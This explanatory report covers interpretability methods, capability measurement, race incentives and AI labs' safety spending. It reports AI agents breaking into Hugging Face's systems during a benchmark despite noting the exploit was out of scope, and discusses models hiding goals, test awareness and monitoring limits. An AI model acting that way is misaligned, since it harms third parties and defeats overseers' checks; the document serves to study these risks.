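# Capability and interpretability: how AI developers divide their effort, and whether understanding can keep pace

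## What interpretability is, and why developers speak of a race

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that explains a model's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. AI companies also do capability research, which aims to make models solve harder problems, work longer without help, or score higher on standard tests called benchmarks. The companies with the most advanced systems, known as frontier models, do both. According to *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, each of them now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

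Some of the people who run these companies doubt that understanding is keeping up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI as a whole was "further ahead than our efforts at interpretability" and was moving very quickly. Judging that claim requires knowing what researchers look for inside a model and how they can tell when they have found it.

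### Why a trained network is opaque to its makers

An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, someone wrote the code for tipping. The developers of a language model instead write a training procedure, which produces the model's behaviour. The model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network can translate or write code. Nobody chose the individual weights, and there is no record of what each one is for. Amodei says such systems are grown more than they are built, repeating a remark by his co-founder Chris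 Olah, who was one of the first people to study the inner workings of neural networks systematically.

A model's developer knows the training method and the data, and can print out every number in the model. But the developer has no translation of those numbers that would explain why the model chose one word over another, or predict what it will do in a situation no one has tested.

### Activations, features and circuits

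The weights stay fixed once training ends, but each layer of the network produces a new list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes a sentence. Most interpretability research is on these activations. They would be simplest to interpret if each neuron (the unit that outputs one of the numbers) stood for one thing. Some neurons in image models do. Amodei recalls a "car detector" that responded when detectors for wheels fired below the body of a car. In language models, Anthropic's researchers found a few such neurons, but the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

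The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts stored along these directions interfere with each other only a little, as long as few are active at once. Each concept then corresponds to a direction across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers call such a direction or pattern a feature, though Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their notion of what exactly a feature is "remains fuzzy".

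The way to read a feature that takes the least computation is with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one for deception, a researcher collects activations from a model's honest and dishonest answers. The researcher then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *c* so that the score *w·a + c*, where *a* is the list of activations for an answer, is high for the dishonest answers and low for the honest ones. The probe can then score new activations with very little computation. However, the researcher has to choose in advance what to look for, and the probe may instead detect something that merely accompanied deception in the examples, such as a fictional setting.

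A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

*a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ*

The *d*'s are the directions in the dictionary, each *f* gives the strength of one of them, *b* is a constant, and *m* is usually much larger than the number of neurons. In the standard version, training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the *f*'s, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and name it; one of Amodei's examples is "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, though Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up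 or down. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is better evidence than a label alone that the feature affects the model's behaviour.

Explaining how a model works requires knowing how its features work together as well as what they are. A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of computation. Lindsey and colleagues give a small example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin), or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

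To find out, they used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces part of the network with a more readable substitute made of features, then graphs which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, "capital" features activated a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital, and both routes led to "say Austin". Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

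This is good evidence for a real intermediate step, since a memorised sentence would contain no separate "Texas" to exchange. But the two-step route is only part of the mechanism, because the graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The example is also a favourable one. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successful cases capture a small fraction of what happens in the model.

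### Looking inside a model and reading what it writes

Probes, SAEs and circuit tracing are white-box methods, which inspect a model's activations or weights. Black-box methods use only the model's output, meaning its answers, its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. Black-box methods are often enough. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to solve a benchmark. Without looking inside the network, investigators could later read in one agent's reasoning that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that the agent should continue anyway, as VandeHei and Allen report.

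Black-box methods are weakest when a model's written reasoning leaves out what mattered. Amodei compares using them to detect deceit to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The reply may be informative, but it would be unwise to rely on it. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that he and others had grown more worried about black-box monitoring because more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in the text.

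White-box work also varies widely in ambition. Mechanistic interpretability in its full form tries to reverse-engineer a network by decomposing it into understandable components and describing how they interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey says this was historically the main focus of Anthropic's team. Other researchers build narrower tools that answer one question about a model, such as whether it is treating a conversation as a test, and accept that nearly everything else stays unexplained. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, favours checking such work on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety problem and have results that researchers can test on today's models. A bigger model leaves more to reverse-engineer, but it may make little difference to a researcher with a single question, provided the tool still works.

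### Amodei's essay of April 2025

In April 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts held, these systems would arrive three to nine years before interpretability could reliably diagnose their problems. This is what he meant by a "race between interpretability and model intelligence", which is different from the commercial race between companies, although one affects the other.

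The MRI in this comparison is a check-up that would be very likely to find a wide range of faults in a finished model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks (tricks that users try to get around a model's safeguards). A developer would scan the model, treat it with further training and scan it again. In a footnote, Amodei likens the scan to a test set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so that they can test the model fairly at the end. Developers should therefore be very hesitant to train a production model directly on the scan's results, because the scan would then no longer be independent evidence.

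Amodei argues that such an instrument is needed because behavioural tests have limits. Training may give a model an unintended ability to deceive, and deception is what these tests are least able to rule out. Without a view inside the models, he wrote, researchers cannot "catch the models red-handed", so little evidence emerges to change the minds of people who find the theoretical arguments about deception compelling or of those who find them laughable. In 2025 he saw no evidence of dangerous behaviour emerging naturally. The later attack on Hugging Face may be an example, though the agents broke into the company to get through a benchmark and were not obviously seeking power.

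Anthropic's goal, in Amodei's words, was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, sooner than the 5 to 10 years forecast for the MRI. He did not say how the two timelines fit together. Detecting most problems is presumably a lower bar than fully diagnosing very advanced systems, but he did not define "most" or "reliably". As grounds for hope, he pointed to the new results on circuits and to an exercise in which a "red team" planted a fault in a model and several "blue teams" found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

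Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, since his company sells the models and, as he says openly, hoped to gain an advantage over competitors by explaining them. He urged rival companies and academics to put more resources into interpretability, and governments to require disclosure of safety practices and to use export controls on chips to gain time. He thought even partial progress would help, because each advance makes it somewhat easier to find a model's problems, whether capability or interpretability is ahead.

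### What "keeping pace" can mean

Capability and interpretability have no unit in common, so whether one keeps pace with the other depends on what one counts.

The most obvious way to compare interpretability with capability is to count the people, computing power and money that go into each. Figures for interpretability alone are hard to find. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 77% rise in the documented workweeks that the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. But alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals that people intend, includes much more than interpretability. Workweeks also measure effort rather than results, and doubling a team's size may not double how much it can explain.

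A stricter measure is the share of a model that researchers can explain. One such estimate is Anthropic's 30 million features out of a possible billion. A looser one is the quarter of prompts on which circuit tracing gave insight. This share can fall even if interpretability improves every year, because the newest models are larger and more complicated than the ones researchers have studied most closely.

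A company about to release a model most needs findings that help it decide whether to go ahead, retrain, restrict access, or distrust what the model writes about itself. A single probe that reliably flagged sabotage would be useful in this way even if it explained almost nothing else, while a catalogue of millions of named features might never change a decision. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, seems to have had usefulness in mind in September 2026 when he wrote, in a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard". He said new techniques, perhaps interpretability-based ones, would be necessary "if we want to keep up".

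### Capability has growth rates, interpretability has no index

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes half of the time. To estimate it, METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. A two-hour horizon means that the tasks typically take people two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

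METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays two of its figures by way of the news outlet The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

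Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on that index.

METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

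All these numbers are uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, METR's error bars ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's internal figures give him some support. In October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own in an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which is well below half, on tasks much shorter than a week. But the same figure was 13% in March. Naam's objection is a reason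 to doubt the level of METR's curve, and perhaps its steepness, but it gives little reason to doubt that the curve is rising.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a proper y-axis, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same change in temperature. He thinks a benchmark can rank models without measuring how much better one is than another. If he is right, "twice the pace" describes how fast the index is rising, but may not describe how fast the underlying ability is improving.

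Interpretability lacks even a disputed index of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues found their own success rate difficult to quantify, and call the field "pre-paradigmatic" and "still in search of the right abstractions". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and other organisations, titled their survey of the field *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers cannot calculate what percentage of a model's features they have explained, because nobody knows how many features it contains. The number that an SAE finds depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose. Usefulness is easier to score, for example by planting faults and counting how many the auditors find, although planted faults may be easier to detect than those that arise by themselves.

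Without an index, Anthropic's 2027 goal has no agreed test. To say that a method detects most of a model's problems, someone would have to know how many problems the model has, including those no method has found. The absence of an index doesn't prove that interpretability is slow.

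## Why competition favours capability research

Without an index, a company also struggles to show customers or investors what its interpretability research has achieved. This is one of several reasons why companies competing to sell AI models tend to put more effort into making them capable than into understanding them. These reasons can apply even if everyone at the company thinks interpretability is important.

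### What a company gains from each kind of research

A company can sell a capability gain as soon as it releases the model, and customers seem to react about as quickly when its models fall behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's 45% revenue growth over the third quarter of 2026 poor for the company. He partly blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice than its rivals', though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip.

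Any commercial return on interpretability research comes later, if at all. Amodei's hopeful forecast in April 2025 was that a reliable "MRI for AI" was 5 to 10 years away. Much of the benefit would also be incidents that never happen, which customers don't pay for. In a draft prospectus for its planned public share sale, which reporters saw in September 2026, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and described the returns as unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That description fits interpretability at least as well as it fits other safety work.

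When the benefits do come, rivals share them. Suppose a method for finding hidden faults costs one company $10 million to develop and would save it and four rivals $4 million each. The industry would gain $10 million overall. But if the inventor publishes the method and the rivals pay nothing for it, the inventor loses $6 million, so it may never start the work. The figures are hypothetical, but the problem is a standard one in economics, called a positive externality.

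Keeping the method secret would solve only part of the problem, because rivals' models would stay as opaque as before. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document that US law requires before a public share sale. It told investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage" to the industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Capability discoveries leak to rivals too, but a company that finds a better training method can sell a better model during the months that rivals need to catch up, and it has no comparable reason to want them to have the method.

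Benchmarks add to the imbalance because a buyer who knows nothing about neural networks can compare two scores, and so can a manager deciding which team gets more staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The company now publishes goals for this work, partly to create pressure for projects that would "otherwise be challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource".

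A company can lose market position if it delays a release to wait for interpretability results. METR estimates that the length of tasks the best models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a company held a model back for three months, the best competing models could by then finish tasks about 1.8 times as long as on the planned release date. Customers may switch to those models instead of waiting. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that neither has a long-term contract committing it to stay. Anthropic's income depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. It therefore warned investors that it could run short of cash if it grows more slowly than it expects, according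 to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Even when no release is pending, the two kinds of research need the same resources. Researchers have to run the model to collect activations, and training a sparse autoencoder takes further computation on the same sort of chip. The company could use those chips to train the next model or to serve paying customers. Many of the engineers who can build such tools could also work on capability. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic said it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive talent and safety.

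### A model of the race

These incentives act on one company at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, and shows how competition between several developers could push all of them towards more risk. The model covers safety precautions in general rather than interpretability.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability *1 − s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

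A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

How much safety the winner chooses depends on what the teams know about each other. In the public-information case, every team knows every capability. Let the leader be ahead of the second team by *D* and choose safety *s*. The second team then has two options:

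- If it stays behind, the leader wins. The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at *1 − e*, so staying behind is worth *s(1 − e)*.
- If it overtakes, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s − D*. It values its own success at 1, so overtaking is worth just under *s − D*.

Overtaking does not pay as long as *s(1 − e) ≥ s − D*, which simplifies to *s ≤ D/e*. The leader wants its AI to succeed, so it takes as much safety as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake:

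*s = min(1, D/e)*

This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result. With a lead of *D* = 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses *s* = 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise *s* to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. The second team is then indifferent between staying behind, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and overtaking, which is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Once *e* is no larger than the lead, the leader takes full precautions.

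To compare this with cases in which teams know less, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety. The average gap between the best two teams is *µ/(n + 1)*, so in the public case the average risk is *1 − µ/(e(n + 1))* when *µ* is no larger than *e*. The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas for three examples.

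| Example | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in all three rows, and the formulas show that this holds whenever there is any risk. In the last row, though, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, so the abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know is too simple. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when both *µ* and *e* are low. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, while a leader that knows every team's capability takes risks when the second team is close behind.

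Adding teams raises the danger when all capabilities are public, because the best two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. It also raises the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the danger at low *µ* but can reduce it at high *µ*, because the weak teams that take risks are then less likely to win.

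Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Every team feels the same enmity, everyone knows how safe each project is, and the teams reach the final outcome without a sequence of moves. The model also has no customers, regulators or early accidents that might make a team more careful, and teams cannot share safety knowledge.

These omissions affect the size of the predicted risk. Public benchmarks give companies a rough idea of each other's capability, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest AI models are level on Epoch AI's index. Taken literally, the theoretical model would put *D* close to zero and predict that the leader takes almost no precautions, but real companies take many. The theoretical model is therefore better evidence for the direction of the pressure than for its strength. It also assumes that each unit of safety lowers a company's score by a full unit.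 An interpretability tool that made an AI model safer without slowing its developer much would weaken the pressure, and a tool that also improved the product could reverse it.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic provides the best-documented case of a company changing its rules because of competitors. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability outran the safeguards. The policy therefore implied a pause but did not expressly promise one, although one critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

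Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever others do, and separately recommends more demanding measures to the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It promises to follow some of the recommendations if it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

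Executives explained the change in similar terms. In June, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone (Fortune, 2026). The news site Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators were involved.

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) blamed slow government action and the poor state of risk measurement as well as competition. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic also thought that one company might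 be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. Fortune reports that the company called the change a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions and denied giving in to market pressure.

On either account, Anthropic based its promises partly on what competitors might do. This is close to what the race model predicts, but the change is to a promise about a future situation, and it does not show that Anthropic would otherwise have paused in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new version has no gate that a model must pass before release, and fears that the company will no longer maintain its ability to pause.

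The policy's history also contains evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. It also says that the policy pushed its own staff to develop better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. Companies seem able to compete on safety while it is affordable. In version 3.0, Anthropic still plans for interpretability to play a meaningful part in assessing whether models have unwanted tendencies once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, and it expects to do this regardless of what its rivals do.

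### What Anthropic told investors

In its S-1, Anthropic says its capability research could outrun its safety research. Its models already contribute to its research and development, so AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The company is especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. Flaws could then pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Developers would want interpretability to detect such inherited flaws, particularly if the model's answers looked normal.

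Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warns that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures and that its own measures may not make up for this. The large cloud companies that supply its computing power also sell competing models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If he is right, competition gives the company a reason to pursue recursive self-improvement, even though it expects that this could leave too little time for evaluation.

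The filing is weaker evidence than its language may suggest. Companies commonly list a very wide range of risks before they sell shares, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and they have a legal reason to list too many rather than too few. Most of these statements describe what could happen, but one passage in the September draft comes closer to describing a present limit. Anthropic wrote that models' possible awareness of its tests creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

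### Forces that favour understanding

Customers may want some of what interpretability offers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that safety and commercial success go together because businesses prefer models that are easy to control and understand. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a bank or a hospital that has to answer for a model's mistakes. However, these buyers can observe only whether the model behaves reliably. Unless a company makes interpretability part of its product, it can improve reliability with more testing and training, without learning much about the computation inside the model.

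Incidents create a stronger incentive. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their agents had broken into outside systems. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some people in the industry thought the pauses resulted directly from a letter, endorsed by both companies, that asked the government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Later that month, OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times. The race model leaves out the fact that companies under heavy competitive pressure sometimes accept a delay.

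But the training pauses came after the incidents. A pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively". An incident may also lead a company to spend on stronger barriers around its test environments, for instance, rather than on interpretability. Such barriers could prevent a repeat even if nobody understood why the agents behaved as they did.

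A company that neglects safety research risks losing skilled researchers as well as its reputation. Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of OpenAI researchers left over concerns about safety. How much this pressure helps interpretability in particular is less clear. A reputation for safety also attracts engineers who will work on capability, and Anthropic has since become OpenAI's chief rival.

### Whether safety research has to happen at the frontier

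Anthropic has answered the charge that it is fuelling the race by arguing that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported this view in 2023, along with an experiment that illustrates it. Hubinger was planning to train a version of Claude with a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then test whether ordinary safety training removed the deception. Kaplan suggested that naive deception might disappear because it is inefficient. Hubinger agreed that this was possible, but that result might only mean that the team had not tried hard enough to produce deception. If more sophisticated deception survives training and only very capable models can manage it, research on weaker models would make safety training look more effective than it is.

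*The Straits Times* points out a problem with this argument in its analysis of the draft prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*. Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful in order to make it safer, yet more powerful AI is more likely to behave in unexpected or dangerous ways. Another problem is that, in the race model, a third team raises the average risk from 67% to 75% when information is public and *µ* and *e* are both 1. A careful entrant might make up for this by discovering safety methods that the others adopt, but this can't be tested in the model because every team in it has the same motives and no team learns from another.

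Researchers can evidently develop and test many interpretability methods without building a frontier model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. With one of these and enough computing power, a university group can record activations, train probes and sparse autoencoders, and suppress or amplify features. It can also give a model a secret goal, as Hubinger planned to do, and check whether its tools detect that goal. Anthropic's own best-known results came from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were not its largest models.

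Open weights are less useful for finding out whether a particular closed model has a fault. The fault may come from training that the open model never had, or appear only at a level of capability that no open model has reached. Outsiders can look for it without building a competing model, but they need the developer's consent to access the closed model or the developer's records. METR needed Anthropic's consent to review its internal data, and Anthropic also decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

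## How AI companies divide people, computing power and money

No leading AI developer appears to publish how much it spends on interpretability, how many people it employs on it, or how much computing power it allots to them. Anthropic's S-1 gives total computing costs but no separate figure for interpretability. OpenAI's 77% rise in workweeks covers safety and alignment together. More specific information has to come from team pages, job adverts, research papers and outsiders' estimates.

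### Interpretability teams, company by company

**Anthropic** gives interpretability a prominent place. Its co-founder Chris Olah leads the research, according to the investment research site Contrary Research. Anthropic's website lists 35 articles by the interpretability team, 50 by the alignment team and 38 by the team that stress-tests its models' capabilities. In its job advert for a *Research Manager, Interpretability*, the company calls interpretability one of its core research bets on AI safety and says the team is hiring engineers and scientists. Neither the list of articles nor the advert gives the team's size.

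**Google DeepMind** has a mechanistic interpretability team and gives away many of its tools. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, the largest open set of such tools at the time, according to VandeHei and Allen. The tools are for DeepMind's open-weight Gemma models, so outside researchers can use them without access to Gemini, its main commercial model. The forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that DeepMind has 30 technical safety staff, though one reader thought it had over 40. Both figures cover much more than interpretability.

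**OpenAI** has published interpretability research but not the size of its interpretability team. The same forum post estimates that OpenAI had 15 technical safety researchers of all kinds in 2025.

**Meta** had about five people in a superintelligence alignment and safety group founded in 2025, according to the post. Meta's main contribution to interpretability may be its open-weight Llama models, which many outside researchers have studied.

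**xAI**, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, reportedly had a safety team of two or three people in early 2026, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of a newspaper column. If so, xAI could have had very few people working on interpretability. VandeHei and Allen wrote that every frontier developer has an interpretability team, but they gave details only for Anthropic and DeepMind.

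Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models but publish no figures for interpretability either. The forum post's list of about 70 technical safety organisations includes a ten-person group at Peking University but no Chinese company. The list draws mainly on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, so the absence of Chinese companies may reflect those sources as much as the companies themselves.

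### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a safety research team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the four years. The team's plans included using AI to automate interpretability, but the promised computing power was for all of its research.

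OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date", meaning by July 2023. People often overstate this as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. If the company had secured 100 units by then, the team would receive 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. That would be 5% of the total if OpenAI later used 100 units a year, and 1% if it used 500. The team's share could therefore fall every year without OpenAI breaking its pledge.

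Several people who knew the team said it did not receive even this. TechCrunch reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had often denied the team's requests for a fraction of the promised computing power. Fortune, which spoke to about six people, reported that the company's leaders repeatedly refused requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. These sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

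Leike and Sutskever both left that month. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and went to Anthropic to lead alignment science, according to the newsletter essay *All at One Company*. Within days, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. In June, OpenAI published some of the team's interpretability work, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on the activations of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's main models.

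OpenAI then interpreted the pledge more broadly. After several US senators asked about it, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This would let OpenAI count work such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and meet the target without giving interpretability researchers any more chips. It has published no figures that would let outsiders check either version. The pledge's original four-year period ends in July 2027.

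No single team took over Superalignment's task. In September 2024, OpenAI set up Mission Alignment, a small team with the broader and less technical job of ensuring that the company's work benefits humanity. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and reassigned its seven members, and its leader became the company's chief futurist, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous web page. OpenAI's alignment research carried on in other teams, and the rise in workweeks suggests that it grew during 2026. Workweeks do not show whether those researchers now get the chips they ask for, which was the subject of the complaint in 2024.

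### What Anthropic spends on computing power

Anthropic's accounts give a better idea of the money on the other side. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026 alone it spent $8.95 billion, nearly four times as much as in the same period a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides these costs by use:

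| Use of computing and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

About two-thirds of the 2026 total therefore went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier it was about half.

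Anthropic has also agreed to buy far more capacity than it uses now. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade. Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the S-1 and got $782 billion to $807 billion. The five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, more than five times Anthropic's annual rate of spending in early 2026.

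Anthropic may not pay the full amount. The total includes up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceXAI, under an arrangement that either company can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027. It also includes the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic only estimates it will pay for Google-designed chips. Other counts are lower. Reuters found $518 billion of planned obligations in the September draft, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* cites a Bloomberg figure of $417 billion committed since the end of 2025. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments of about $269 billion, largely regardless of how much capacity it uses.

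### Why these totals cannot be split into capability and safety

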